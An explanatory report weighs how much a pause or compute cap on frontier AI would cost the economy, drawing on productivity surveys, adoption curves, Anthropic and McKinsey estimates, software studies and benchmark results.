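AI Frontiers traces the disagreement to three questions that affect the cost of a pause in different ways. One is whether AI will learn to do tasks where success is hard to measure, such as diagnosing a patient or teaching a class. Acemoglu doubts it will, while Korinek expects AI to learn progressively harder tasks as developers use more computing power and data. If Korinek is right, a pause would delay the use of AI in a large part of the economy.

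The path also depends on how quickly firms and institutions can absorb AI. Goldman Sachs expects AI to add 1.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade, while the OECD's models give barely 0.5, because regulation, liability and professional licensing slow adoption. Hospitals and courts would be slow to adopt existing models as well as new ones, so slow absorption lowers output with or without a restriction. It can also keep the loss from a pause small. A hospital that wouldn't use next year's model until 2032 loses little if a pause delays that model to 2028.

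The last question is whether AI can automate research, which the task formula leaves out. If AI produces new ideas, and each improvement leads to more, growth could rise year after year. AI Frontiers gives the example of 2 percent growth in the first year, 8 percent in the fifth and 25 percent in the tenth. At the end of the tenth year, a one-year delay would leave output 20 percent lower.

The research group Epoch AI has built the best-known model of this kind of acceleration, described in a 2025 paper by Erdil and colleagues that Korinek and colleagues cite. The model links spending on computing power to AI's abilities, and those abilities to economic output. More computing power lets AI do more of the economy's work, and the extra output pays for still more computing power. A limit on computing power would interrupt this process directly, so an economist who takes the unrestricted path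 from such a model will estimate a far higher cost for a cap than the task formula could produce. That result depends on the process continuing for years without running into another shortage.

Forecasts from economic consultancies are closer to the task formula's results. *The economic impact of AI*, by Oxford Economics, projects in its central case that AI will raise American productivity by about 3.5 percent over the next decade. It also describes three other pathways. In Breakthrough, firms adopt AI quickly and workers move easily to new jobs, and the GDP of the G7 countries is 8 percent higher by 2060. In Disruption, productivity gains are similar, but rigid labour markets cause lasting unemployment. In Disappointment, AI falls short of what financial markets already expect, and GDP is 4 percent lower.

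Spread over 34 years, a gain of 8 percent is less than a quarter of a percentage point a year. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario produces a gain four times as large by 2030. The two aren't fully comparable, because Oxford Economics' central case must already include some gains from AI, since GDP falls below it when AI disappoints. Using that case as the economy without AI would attribute some of AI's benefits to other causes.

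### Whether forecasters disagree about AI or about economics

In 2025, the economist Tom Cunningham collected published forecasts of AI's economic effects and concluded that forecasters differ mainly over how capable AI will become, and much less over its current effects, how fast people will adopt it, or how well its work can replace human work. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) similarly attributes the spread in forecasts to AI researchers expecting artificial general intelligence while most economists do not.

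The task formula gives a productivity gain 20 times as large in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario as in their modest one. Coverage is 2.5 times as large and the logarithmic saving per task about 2.7 times as large, so capabilities account for a factor of 6.7. Adoption is three times as large and accounts for the rest. Capabilities therefore explain most of the difference, as Cunningham's view implies, but adoption explains more than a third of it on a logarithmic scale.

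Karger and colleagues tested the claim by surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts from industry and policy, 38 "superforecasters" with records of unusually accurate predictions, and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents judged how likely AI progress by 2030 was to be slow, moderate or rapid, and forecast economic growth in each case. In the rapid scenario, AI outperforms humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. In the slow scenario, AI is an assistant that can write a decent literature review and do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.

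On average, the economists gave slow progress a 39 percent chance, moderate progress 47 percent and rapid progress 14 percent. Yet their median forecast for annual GDP growth from 2025 to 2029 was only 2.5 percent overall and 3.3 percent if AI progress is rapid. For 2045 to 2049, economists forecast annual growth of 3.5 percent under rapid progress, while AI experts forecast 5.3 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the same survey, gives the economists' reasons for their forecasts. They noted that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity, that power plants and data centres take years to build, and that an ageing population and trade wars may offset some of the gains. The 20% of respondents with the highest growth forecasts put more weight on scientific breakthroughs.

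Karger and colleagues attributed about 84 percent of the variation in the economists' growth forecasts to each economist's own uncertainty. Another 16.1 percent came from different views about growth given the same AI progress, and only 0.3 percent from different views about how likely each kind of progress was. The economists therefore disagreed with each other almost entirely about economics rather than AI progress, which is the opposite of what Cunningham found.

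Part of the reason is that if economists think even rapid progress adds only about a percentage point to growth, they can disagree widely about its probability without changing their growth forecasts much. A quarter of them put the probability of rapid progress at 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter put it at 20 percent or more. Moving 13 percentage points of probability from slow to rapid progress would raise expected growth by less than 0.2 percentage points.

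The scenarios may also hide some disagreement about capabilities. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so one respondent may imagine AI that slightly outperforms people while another imagines something far beyond them. Karger and colleagues accept that some of the disagreement they attribute to economics could actually be about capabilities, though respondents' written reasons suggest to them that the effect is small. Few respondents seem to have expected explosive growth, and for this analysis Karger and colleagues treated any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent.

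Another of their findings counts against Cunningham more directly. A separate panel surveyed in February 2026 thought rapid AI progress more likely than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but its economic forecasts, including those for growth, were much the same.

The two findings probably describe different groups. Cunningham is right about the extremes of the published forecasts, where Acemoglu and the writers on explosive growth describe different technologies. Most economists, however, disagree about the economic effects of a given technology. An estimate of the cost of a pause therefore depends on assumptions about those effects as well as about how capable AI would become. Two people could expect the same models in 2030 and still disagree about whether delaying them would lower growth by a tenth of a percentage point or by several points.

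The survey's forecasts also give a rough estimate of the loss. For 2025 to 2029, economists forecast annual growth of 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow and 2.5 percent overall. If a restriction moved the economy from the overall forecast to the slow one for five years, output would end up 2.4 percent lower. If progress would otherwise have been rapid, output would end up 6.1 percent lower. The slow scenario differs from a pause because respondents imagined slow progress rather than a rule against faster progress. But the AI in that scenario is modest enough that today's models, without further improvement, might do much of the cognitive work it describes.

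The public expects AI to have a larger effect. Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults in August 2026 and ran each complete set of answers through their model. In the median result, GDP in 2030 was 8.6 percent higher than without AI, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of the results ranged from 3 to 19 percent. About 30 percent of respondents expected AI to save no time, even on tasks that suit it.

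### How much of each forecast a pause would withhold

If a forecaster expects little from AI, a pause can't cost much. A high forecast makes a pause expensive only to the extent that the gains depend on better models. Korinek and colleagues did not separate these gains from the rest, but their inputs make it possible to do so roughly. Suppose a pause had held task coverage and the saving per task at their mid-2026 values, while adoption kept rising as each scenario assumes. The task formula then gives the following gains in total factor productivity by 2030, compared with no AI:

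| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI keeps improving | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
| Coverage and saving stay at mid-2026 values | 0.5% | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Only the saving stays at its mid-2026 value | 0.7% | 2.5% | 8.1% |

The loss is the difference between the top row and one of the rows below it. With both inputs frozen, the loss from a pause lasting until 2030 is 0.2 percentage points of productivity in the modest scenario, 2.1 in the substantial one and 12.1 in the extreme one. That is about 30 percent of AI's total gain in the modest scenario but 84 percent in the extreme one. A high forecast therefore implies a larger loss, because the total gain is larger and a larger share of it comes from models that don't exist yet.

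The table includes the bottom row because the coverage figure for mid-2026 is probably too low for this purpose. That figure counts only tasks for which people already made significant use of Claude, Anthropic's model, in late 2025, and it gives half weight to tasks where Claude only assisted. Current models can surely help with some tasks for which few people use them yet.

The coverage that Korinek and colleagues assume for 2030 lies within the range that Eloundou and colleagues earlier judged feasible for language models with suitable software. If Eloundou and colleagues were right, people could reach the 2030 coverage with existing models, and a pause would prevent only the growth in the saving per task. The loss would then be zero in the modest scenario, 0.7 points of productivity in the substantial one and 6.3 in the extreme one. In the extreme scenario, the estimated loss therefore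 differs by almost six points depending on whether existing models could cover half of the economy's work. That difference is about twice the whole gain from AI in the substantial scenario.

Losses in GDP would be larger, because a pause would also reduce investment. In the substantial scenario, Korinek and colleagues' approximate equation for output implies that freezing both inputs would leave GDP in 2030 about 4 percent above its level without AI, instead of 8.3 percent. In the extreme scenario, GDP would be about 8 percent above that level, instead of 32.4 percent.

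The growth rates in 2030 give a rough upper limit on the loss from a shorter pause. If a one-year pause delayed all of AI's economic effects by a year, including those from the spread of existing models, output at the start of 2030 would be 0.4 percent lower than otherwise in the modest scenario, 3.3 percent lower in the substantial one and 12.5 percent lower in the extreme one. The true loss in each scenario should be smaller, because people would keep adopting existing models during the pause.

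A pause might also change adoption. Firms may be less eager to adopt weaker models, or, as Amodei suggested, they may build more around models that stay the same. In the extreme scenario, this has little effect on the loss, which would rise from 12.1 points to 13.3 if adoption with frozen models reached only 30 percent instead of 60.

In the substantial scenario, it matters more that the estimator uses the same adoption speed on both paths unless there is a reason for a difference. Someone who took the unrestricted path from the substantial scenario and the spread of existing models from the modest one would put the loss at 2.7 points instead of 2.1. Nearly a quarter of the 2.7 points would come from combining an optimistic forecast with a pessimistic one rather than from the pause.

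## Estimating what current systems could still deliver

If every laboratory stopped training better models tomorrow, AI's contribution to output would keep growing for some time. Korinek and colleagues estimated that in mid-2026 people used AI for only a tenth of the work it could already do, so most of the value of existing models had yet to be realized. How much these models would add under a pause or cap depends on how quickly adoption would rise and where it would level off.

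### The adoption curve

New technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. At the start there are few users for others to copy, and by the end there are few people left to persuade. On a graph, adoption over time looks like a stretched S. Economists often describe it with the logistic formula

A(t) = K / (1 + e^(−b(t − m)))

Here A is the adoption share after t years, K is the ceiling it approaches, b is the speed of spread, and m is the time when adoption reaches half its ceiling and is rising fastest.

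Suppose people use AI for 10 percent of the work it could help with, the ceiling for today's models is 60 percent, and b is 0.5. Adoption reaches 21 percent after two years, 43 percent after five and 58 percent after ten. It rises by 5 percentage points in the first year, by 7 in the fourth and by only 1 in the tenth.

Now suppose that better models would raise the ceiling to 80 percent without changing the speed. Adoption would then be 22 percent after two years and 76 percent after ten. Freezing the models would therefore lower adoption by about 1 point after two years but 18 points after ten, because the ceiling has little effect until adoption gets close to it. On this curve, a short pause would reduce adoption far less than a permanent cap.

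The result changes if better models are also easier to adopt. With b at 0.7 and the higher ceiling, adoption would reach 29 percent after two years, and the freeze would lower adoption by 8 points instead of 1. Better models could be easier to adopt if, say, an agent can take over a job after a single email, while a chatbot needs someone to ask it one question at a time.

The ceiling is also hard to measure early on. An economist with two years of adoption data could barely distinguish a ceiling of 60 percent from one of 80 percent, although the cost of a cap depends largely on which is correct.

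### Why adoption is slow

Electricity is the standard historical case. It could power factories in 1882, as Verschuere and Cameron point out in a summary of their work on AI and the economy, but it didn't show up in productivity statistics for decades. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor and kept the shaft. The big gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, which let them arrange the building around the order of the work.

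The economic historian Paul David made this example famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and took roughly two more decades to reach half. Many of the gains came from outside the factory. *McKinsey Quarterly* gives the example of refrigeration, which changed how people sold food and shipped it around the world.

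Electrification is good evidence that adoption takes a long time, but weaker evidence about the effects of a pause, because engineers kept improving motors and power stations throughout. Nobody knows how much factories would have gained if motors had not improved after 1882.

Jones and Tonetti come closer to testing a freeze. They calculated that if American businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while their machines and everything else improved at the usual rate, total factor productivity in the private business sector would have grown 87 percent less between 1950 and 2023. Most of the growth came from using machines for more tasks rather than from using better machines for the same tasks.

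Even a permanent cap on AI wouldn't freeze the list of automated tasks, because firms could keep giving existing models new kinds of work. Jones and Tonetti's result suggests how much growth could suffer once firms ran out of such work.

Reorganising also costs money before it earns any. Suppose a firm of 100 people takes five of them off their normal jobs for a year to redesign the office around AI. Output falls by about 5 percent while the payroll stays the same, so measured productivity falls. The new way of working is a valuable asset, but the national accounts mostly don't count it as output. Productivity recovers later, when the redesign raises output. Economists call this dip and recovery the productivity J-curve. According to the International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Productivity and Labor* (2026), whether the recovery comes depends on complementary investments like this redesign.

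The J-curve could mislead anyone judging a pause while it was happening. Productivity might well rise in the first two years of the pause, as firms finished reorganisations they had already begun. That wouldn't show that the pause had no economic cost, since productivity might have risen even faster with better models.

### How far adoption has got

Surveys of AI adoption produce very different results, partly because they count different things. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey report by Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui (2026), found that 89 percent of respondents' organisations used AI in some way, but only 54 percent of those with more than $1 billion in annual revenue and a third of smaller ones were scaling it across the enterprise. Fewer were scaling AI agents. Among respondents from the larger organisations, 40 percent said they were doing so, up from 27 percent a year earlier,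 while the share among smaller organisations stayed at 22 percent.

The US Census Bureau asks firms of every size more narrowly whether they have used AI to produce goods or services in the past two weeks. In the second quarter of 2025, about 9 percent said they had. McKinsey's survey counts a multinational as a user even if only one marketing team uses AI, while most of the firms the Census Bureau's survey covers are very small.

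Surveys by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming found that more than half of working-age American adults used generative AI in August 2025, but workers used it in only 5.7 percent of their working hours. Someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as an adopter but has barely begun to change how they work.

Many users also don't use the best model. In the spring 2026 data behind Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), Opus, the more capable class of Claude model, handled 54 percent of sessions in the company's coding tool but only 10 percent of conversations in its chat and office products. Simple requests, such as for a recipe, don't need Opus, which also costs more to run. Still, some of the gains that seem to depend on future progress may already be available to people who aren't using the strongest existing models.

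### Adding up the time saved

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains*, from November 2025, holds capability fixed more explicitly than the other estimates built on existing AI. Anthropic's researchers sampled 100,000 conversations with Claude and had Claude estimate how long a professional would have taken to do each task alone, and how long the user and Claude took together. The average task would have taken 1.4 hours and cost $55 in wages, and AI cut the time by about 80 percent.

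The researchers then matched the conversations to the tasks in a standard list of American occupations and weighted each saving by that task's share of national wages. They assumed no saving on tasks that didn't appear in the sample. If the whole economy adopted AI over ten years, labour productivity would rise by an extra 1.8 percent a year, and total factor productivity by 1.1 percent.

The calculation assumes that neither the models nor people's skill in using them improves for ten years. This is close to the restricted path for a cap imposed in autumn 2025, but a little pessimistic, because people would surely get better at using the models they had. It is even more pessimistic for a cap imposed today, because today's models can do more.

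Other factors bias the estimate upward. The researchers couldn't see any work users did after a conversation, such as checking or fixing the answer. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings, including 56, 40, 26 and 14 percent, and in some cases AI slowed people down. Claude's estimates of how long tasks take are also imperfect, though not much worse than people's. On 1,000 software tasks, its estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the recorded completion times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates.

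In January 2026, Anthropic repeated the exercise with a million conversations and tested two of the weak points. It reduced each saving to reflect how often Claude failed at that kind of task, and it allowed for bottlenecks, where slow tasks hold back the gains from fast ones.

Bottlenecks matter because of how the original method adds up savings. Take a teacher who spends half the day preparing lessons and half teaching, and suppose AI makes preparation five times as fast. Under the original method, the teacher becomes 2.24 times as productive (the square root of five). In effect, the method assumes that the teacher still spends half the day on preparation and produces five times as many lesson plans. If the teacher instead keeps preparation and teaching in their old proportions, the same work takes 60 percent as long, and the teacher becomes only 1.67 times as productive.

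The elasticity of substitution measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. The original method sets it at 1. Anthropic's formula gives the 1.67 in this example when the elasticity is 0.5.

| Assumption | Extra labour productivity growth per year | Approximate total after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Original method | 1.8 points | 20% |
| Reduced for failed tasks | 1.0–1.2 points | 10–13% |
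| Bottlenecks (elasticity 0.5) | 0.7–0.9 points | 7–9% |
| Failed tasks and bottlenecks | 0.6–0.8 points | 6–8% |
| Easy substitution (elasticity 1.5) | 2.2–2.6 points | 24–29% |
| Original method with rare tasks included | about 5 points | 63% |

In a $30 trillion economy, the range from 6 to 20 percent is worth roughly $1.9 trillion to $5.9 trillion a year by the end of the decade. All these figures assume that everyone adopts AI. If adoption stopped at 60 percent, they would shrink by roughly two-fifths.

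The last row, which Anthropic reported in a footnote, deserves more attention. The original method ignores any task that appears fewer than 200 times in a million conversations. Including every task that appears at least 15 times nearly triples the estimate. People may rarely use Claude for a task because it does the task badly, or because hardly anyone has tried. To the extent that the second reason holds, existing models could deliver much more than 1.8 points, and that gain would still be available during a pause.

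### Counting only the work that pays

Saving an hour of someone's time isn't worth much if the AI costs nearly as much as the person. In October 2026, McKinsey published an estimate that takes this into account. As ZDNet Korea's *AI에 일 맡기면…CEO는 시간당 20달러 아끼고 웨이터는 손해* (2026) explains the method, the value for each kind of work is

value = hours AI could take over × (hourly cost of the worker − hourly cost of using AI)

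The cost of using AI includes the time people spend reviewing and redoing its work. McKinsey added up only the cases where AI is cheaper and arrived at $2.52 trillion a year worldwide, including $960 billion in the United States.

Handing an hour of a chief executive's work to a model saves about $20 on average worldwide, and handing over an hour of a lawyer's work saves about $15. Handing over an hour of a waiter's work loses about $2. For software development, the saving is about $33 an hour in the United States but only $6 on average worldwide, because wages vary by country and McKinsey assumed that the models cost the same everywhere.

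This estimate nearly holds capability fixed, since it uses current costs and existing kinds of work. But it has no date, and it isn't a forecast of GDP. According to EconoTimes' *McKinsey Models $850 Billion Cut to AI Work Value Under Higher Costs* (2026), it leaves out spending on infrastructure, training and organisational change. The saved hours raise output only if people use them productively.

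McKinsey also calculated that if AI cost 30 percent more, the total would fall by $850 billion, to $1.67 trillion. A 30 percent increase could remove that much only if firms were spending at least $2.8 trillion a year on AI in McKinsey's baseline. The work they handed over to AI would then have cost at least $5.4 trillion without it, so AI saves at most 47 percent of the cost of that work.

Conversely, if AI became 30 percent cheaper, the total would rise by at least $850 billion, because firms would save more on every hour of work they already handed over to AI and would hand over more hours. Under the pause Guthmann described, developers could keep making existing models cheaper to run, so the restricted path would include part of this gain. Cheaper computing wouldn't reduce the cost of human review, though more reliable models might.

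An unreliable model can still be worth using if its work is quick to check. ZDNet Korea describes a rule that McKinsey took from David Tepper, chief executive of Ascerta, under which an agent is worth using if its chance of success is greater than the time it takes to check its work divided by the time it takes to do the work yourself. If a task takes an hour and checking takes ten minutes, the agent needs to succeed only about 17 percent of the time. Better ways of checking could therefore make a frozen model useful for more work.

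A 2025 study led by MIT approached the same problem by comparing AI tools with workers' skills. It found that existing tools overlap with skills that account for 11.7 percent of American wages, or about $1.2 trillion a year, according to Space Daily's *A 2025 MIT-led study mapped 32,000 skills across 923 occupations* (2026). That is what employers pay for the work AI might do, before subtracting the cost of using AI. The comparable amount implied by McKinsey's American figures is at least $2 trillion, though McKinsey also counted benefits and employers' overheads.

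McKinsey's *Skills reset for the AI age* puts the value of AI agents and robots in the United States at about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030, three times the $960 billion. The difference between the two figures does not measure the value of better models, because the larger one includes robots and comes from an automation scenario, not from current costs. McKinsey expects the result to depend less on breakthroughs than on how firms redesign work and how fast people learn new skills.

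### A ceiling set by people

Verschuere and Cameron build their estimate around the adoption curve. For each job, they estimate the share of tasks that AI can do from start to finish, which they call "workflow completeness". They combine this with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process gains when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Verschuere and Cameron put the share of work AI can do at 75 percent in customer service and 12 percent in construction. Even if AI did its share instantly, customer service would go only four times as fast, and construction only 1.14 times as fast. If AI did its share of customer service five times as fast as a person, the whole job would already go 2.5 times as fast.

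Verschuere and Cameron assume that adoption follows an S-shaped curve towards these ceilings, and forecast that AI will add about $1.5 trillion to American output within five years and $2 trillion in the long run. Those gains are about 5 percent and 7 percent of a $30 trillion economy. Most of the gain comes early because adoption rises fastest in the middle of the curve.

This forecast assumes that AI capabilities keep improving, so its $2 trillion includes some gains that need better models. Verschuere and Cameron argue that better models won't raise the ceiling on what AI could eventually do, because the remaining work is physical, regulated or dependent on personal relationships. But their forecast also depends on an "innovation rate", the speed at which AI becomes technically able to do each task, and a pause would slow it down.

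They also think the innovation rate matters least in the near term, because firms are so far behind in using the AI they already have. If that's right, a two-year pause would leave most of the $1.5 trillion intact. A permanent cap is riskier for their forecast. Their fixed ceiling may also be too low, because regulators who now insist that a radiologist sign off on every scan might change their minds about a system with a long enough record of being right.

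Verschuere and Cameron also argue that much of the gain has already arrived. They find that productivity in the most exposed sectors is 11 percentage points higher than before 2022, and that output is $642 billion above its earlier trend. Differences in exposure to AI account for about 70 percent of the variation in productivity gains between sectors. This suggests that AI contributed to the gains, but the exposed sectors include technology and finance, which differ from construction in many ways besides their use of AI. The AI investment boom has also brought technology firms a great deal of revenue. Both economists work for Liminal Capital, a trading adviser, and disclose that it may hold its own positions in AI companies.

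### What people would lose without access

*What is Generative AI Worth?*, by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, estimates the consumer surplus from chatbots, which GDP omits, from surveys of how much money representative samples of American adults would accept to give up chatbots for a month. The average was $98 in July 2025 and $124.50 in March 2026, while the number of users grew from 98 million to 115 million. Multiplying the average by 12 months and by the number of users gives an annual surplus of $116 billion in 2025 and $172 billion in 2026.

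Each survey holds capability fixed because it asked people to value the chatbots they had at the time. The growth between the surveys is harder to interpret. If only the number of users had changed, the total would have reached $135 billion. The other $37 billion came from users valuing chatbots more, perhaps because the models had improved or people had found more uses for them. People could keep finding uses during a pause, even though the models would stop improving.

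The median value was only $11.40 in 2026, well below the average, so a minority of users who value chatbots very highly account for most of the total. People also tend to demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. The $172 billion is mainly relevant to a ban on use, because people would keep that value under a pause.

Italy provided a test of losing access to ChatGPT. On 31 March 2023, its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there until 28 April. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers in Italy and other European countries. Output in Italy fell by about 50 percent in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered. Italians' use of tools for bypassing internet restrictions also rose, which helps explain the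 recovery.

The drop in output does not show that ChatGPT was doing half of Italy's programming, because some of the loss probably came from time spent trying to regain access. Kreitmeir and Raschky's results were quite different in a later version of the study, which used daily data on more than 36,000 programmers. Less experienced Italians briefly produced more and better code without ChatGPT, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks.

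Service outages provide shorter tests. Qiang Cheng, Pengkai Lin and Yue Zhao found that investors traded fewer shares while ChatGPT was down, especially in companies that had just released news. This is good evidence that some investors were using ChatGPT to interpret the news, but trading volume doesn't measure output, and investors can often make the same trade a few hours later.

An outage or a four-week ban is too short for firms to reorganise. Both show how much people depend on a tool today, which is a poor guide to how much more they would gain from it over ten years.

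### Why the gains are hard to find in company accounts

Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, thinks most companies that use AI aren't doing better yet. They ought to be by now if existing models are worth trillions of dollars. Slok wrote in October that AI had delivered "zero financial payoff to corporate America outside of tech" (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies but are flat across the rest of the S&P 500. Slok also found no sign of AI in the San Francisco Fed's measure of total factor productivity.

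Company surveys support the same conclusion. In McKinsey's survey, eight in ten people who used AI said it made them more productive, but the share reporting any effect on company earnings was 37 percent, unchanged from a year earlier, according to ZDNet Korea's *"AI로 일 빨라졌다" 80%…"AI가 이익에 기여" 37%뿐* (2026). A Belfer Center review cites a Deloitte study in which 40 percent of respondents reported cost savings and 20 percent reported higher revenue. Such surveys often cover older kinds of AI too, so the figures for generative AI alone may be lower.

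Defenders of the larger estimates can reasonably reply that profits don't measure output. If every insurer uses AI to handle claims more cheaply, competition may pass the savings on to customers and leave profit margins unchanged. Defenders can also point to the J-curve, in which costs come before benefits. Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits across the economy.

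Analysts can use the J-curve to excuse almost any disappointing result, because a technology that will pay off in five years can look the same today as one that never will. Flat revenue per worker is harder to explain away than flat margins, unless firms have cut prices in ways that the inflation adjustment misses. Slok and the two Liminal economists can't both be entirely right, since Slok sees no payoff outside technology and they see large gains in finance.

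Software is a useful place to look for an explanation because programmers adopted AI early and leave detailed records. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studies more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It compares each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week a year earlier, because contemporaries who seemed not to use AI might have used it privately.

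After adopting all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 180 percent more commits, which are saved bundles of changes, but worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more software. New apps became more common in several major app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of the four marketplaces Demirer and colleagues examined.

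They attribute this to people still having to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human work that follows it, half the value used in the bottleneck rows of the table. Their estimate measures substitution between stages of production, not between the tasks in one person's job. Still, if other work resembles software, even Anthropic's estimate of 0.6 to 0.8 points a year may be too high.

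A 30 percent rise in releases is still a large gain for most technologies. Demirer and colleagues couldn't observe software that companies build for their own use, which may account for much of the benefit, and they could judge quality only indirectly. New apps may also need more than three months to find users. Firms have had little time since agents arrived to change how they review code, and a pause would give them more.

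The evidence on newer tools supports the opposite conclusion. Autocomplete alone raised software releases by only 10 percent, so most of the gain in finished software came from later generations of tools, even though people still reviewed the work, and a pause in 2022 would have prevented that later gain.

The cost of a pause therefore depends on why the accounts are disappointing. Slok believes mainstream companies don't need the latest model and won't pay for it. If a firm gains nothing from AI because its managers won't change how the office works, next year's model may not help either, and a pause would cost the firm very little. If instead the AI gets one invoice in ten wrong and someone has to check them all, a more accurate model could start saving money within weeks, and a pause would delay all of those savings.

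## Estimating what only more capable systems would deliver

Estimating the value of the savings that a pause would delay requires knowing how much output each step in capability adds. Few of the many researchers who measure whether new models are better than old ones also measure what the improvement is worth.

### The same task with different models

The cleanest method is to give people the same task and vary only the model. The economist Ali Merali did this in *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, which bases its ten-year forecast on the results. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks such as evaluating vendor contracts or analysing a statistical test. Merali randomly assigned each participant one of 13 models or no AI. A task took about 26 minutes on average and paid $15, or $30 if an experienced professional graded the work at least 5 out of 7.

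The 8 percent yearly fall in the time a task took is an average over different kinds of work. The fall was 10.7 percent a year for analysis and writing, but only 4.8 percent for tasks that needed several tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Merali could not distinguish the smaller figure from zero. Merali attributes about 56 percent of the overall improvement to greater computing power and 44 percent to better algorithms, so a cap on computing power alone might leave nearly half of the yearly improvement in place.

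The 8 percent figure may overstate what newer models add. In the analysis by release date, Merali counts people without AI as if they had a model from November 2022, so the trend may partly reflect the benefit of having any AI at all. Access to AI raised earnings by $0.56 a minute, while the trend was an increase of $0.019 a minute for each month later a model was released. If the average model came out two years after November 2022, a line from the group without AI to the average user would rise by about $0.023 a month, even if all 13 models were equally good. Comparing models by computing power avoids this problem. In that comparison, ten times as much computing power cut the time taken by about 6 percent, but a result that size could easily have arisen by chance (p = 0.31).

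When the models worked alone, the average quality grade of their work rose by half a point for every tenfold increase in computing power, and the best scored above 6 out of 7. People without AI averaged 3.5 on the same kind of task. People with AI averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had, as they improved the weak models' drafts but made the strong models' drafts worse.

If people keep editing this way, better models will save them time without improving their work. Existing models could raise the quality of that work by more than a full grade if people learned to leave good drafts alone. This gain needs no new model, so it belongs on the restricted path.

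Merali earlier ran a similar experiment with 300 professional translators, also published as *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*. Ten times as much computing power made the translators 12.3 percent faster, about twice the effect in the later experiment, and less skilled translators gained four times as much as more skilled ones. The value of a better model depends on the task and on who is doing it, so an estimator can't safely apply one rate of improvement to the whole economy.

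### From test scores to output

Merali's participants worked in a chat window with few tools, on tasks that took less than an hour. Agents can now take on whole projects, and tests of those abilities show much faster progress.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested models on tasks from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The best models' work was approaching the professionals' in quality and had been improving at a roughly constant rate. Models also did better when they had more time to reason, more background on the task or better supporting software. People could keep making all three improvements under a pause.

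The Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti et al., 2025) measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025. In November 2026, Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent, compared with about 21 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

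*Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's staff gave them in October, up from 23 percent in March. The October rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. These figures depend on which tasks researchers choose to hand over, so the rise understates progress if they try harder tasks as the agents improve, and overstates it if they have learned which tasks to avoid.

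None of these scores is an amount of output. Suppose a client would pay a freelancer $1,000 for a project, and checking an agent's version costs $200. If the agent fails, the client still has to pay the freelancer. Ignoring the price of the AI, the average saving per project is

saving = $1,000 × success rate − $200

At a success rate of 2.5 percent, the agent is worth nothing to the client, who would lose money by trying it. At 21 percent it saves $10, and at 41.3 percent it saves $213, so the saving rises about twentyfold while the score roughly doubles. If checking cost only $20, the saving would rise from $190 to $393, about the same proportional rise as the score. If checking cost $450, even the best agent would not be worth using. An estimator who assumes that value rises in line with test scores could therefore overestimate or underestimate the gain.

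The freelance projects are also a small and unusual part of the economy. A client can describe such a project in writing and judge the finished file, which isn't true of running a hospital ward. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas separates studies of particular tasks from data on whole sectors, and notes that agents such as Claude Code are too new to appear in the economic numbers.

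Progress is also getting more expensive. EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* describes a chart of gains on an index tracked by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. Each $1 billion of AI spending brought 6.58 points in 2024 but only 0.76 in the third quarter of 2026. A pause would let some of that money, and the engineers and chips it pays for, go to other work. But a point may be worth much more now than in 2024, as it was for the client whose saving rose from $10 to $213.

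### What buyers reveal

Buyers' choices between cheaper models and better ones are evidence of what capability is worth to them. If an old model costs $100 a month and a new one costs $150, a firm that switches presumably expects at least $50 a month of extra value, and a firm that keeps the old model presumably expects less. With enough price differences like this, an economist could estimate the value of each step in capability without using test scores.

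The speed at which users leave old models is less informative. Rapid switching shows that people prefer the new model, but not how much output they would lose without it. When a new model costs the same as the old one, even a slight improvement gives almost everyone a reason to switch. Some users also have no choice, because developers retire old models.

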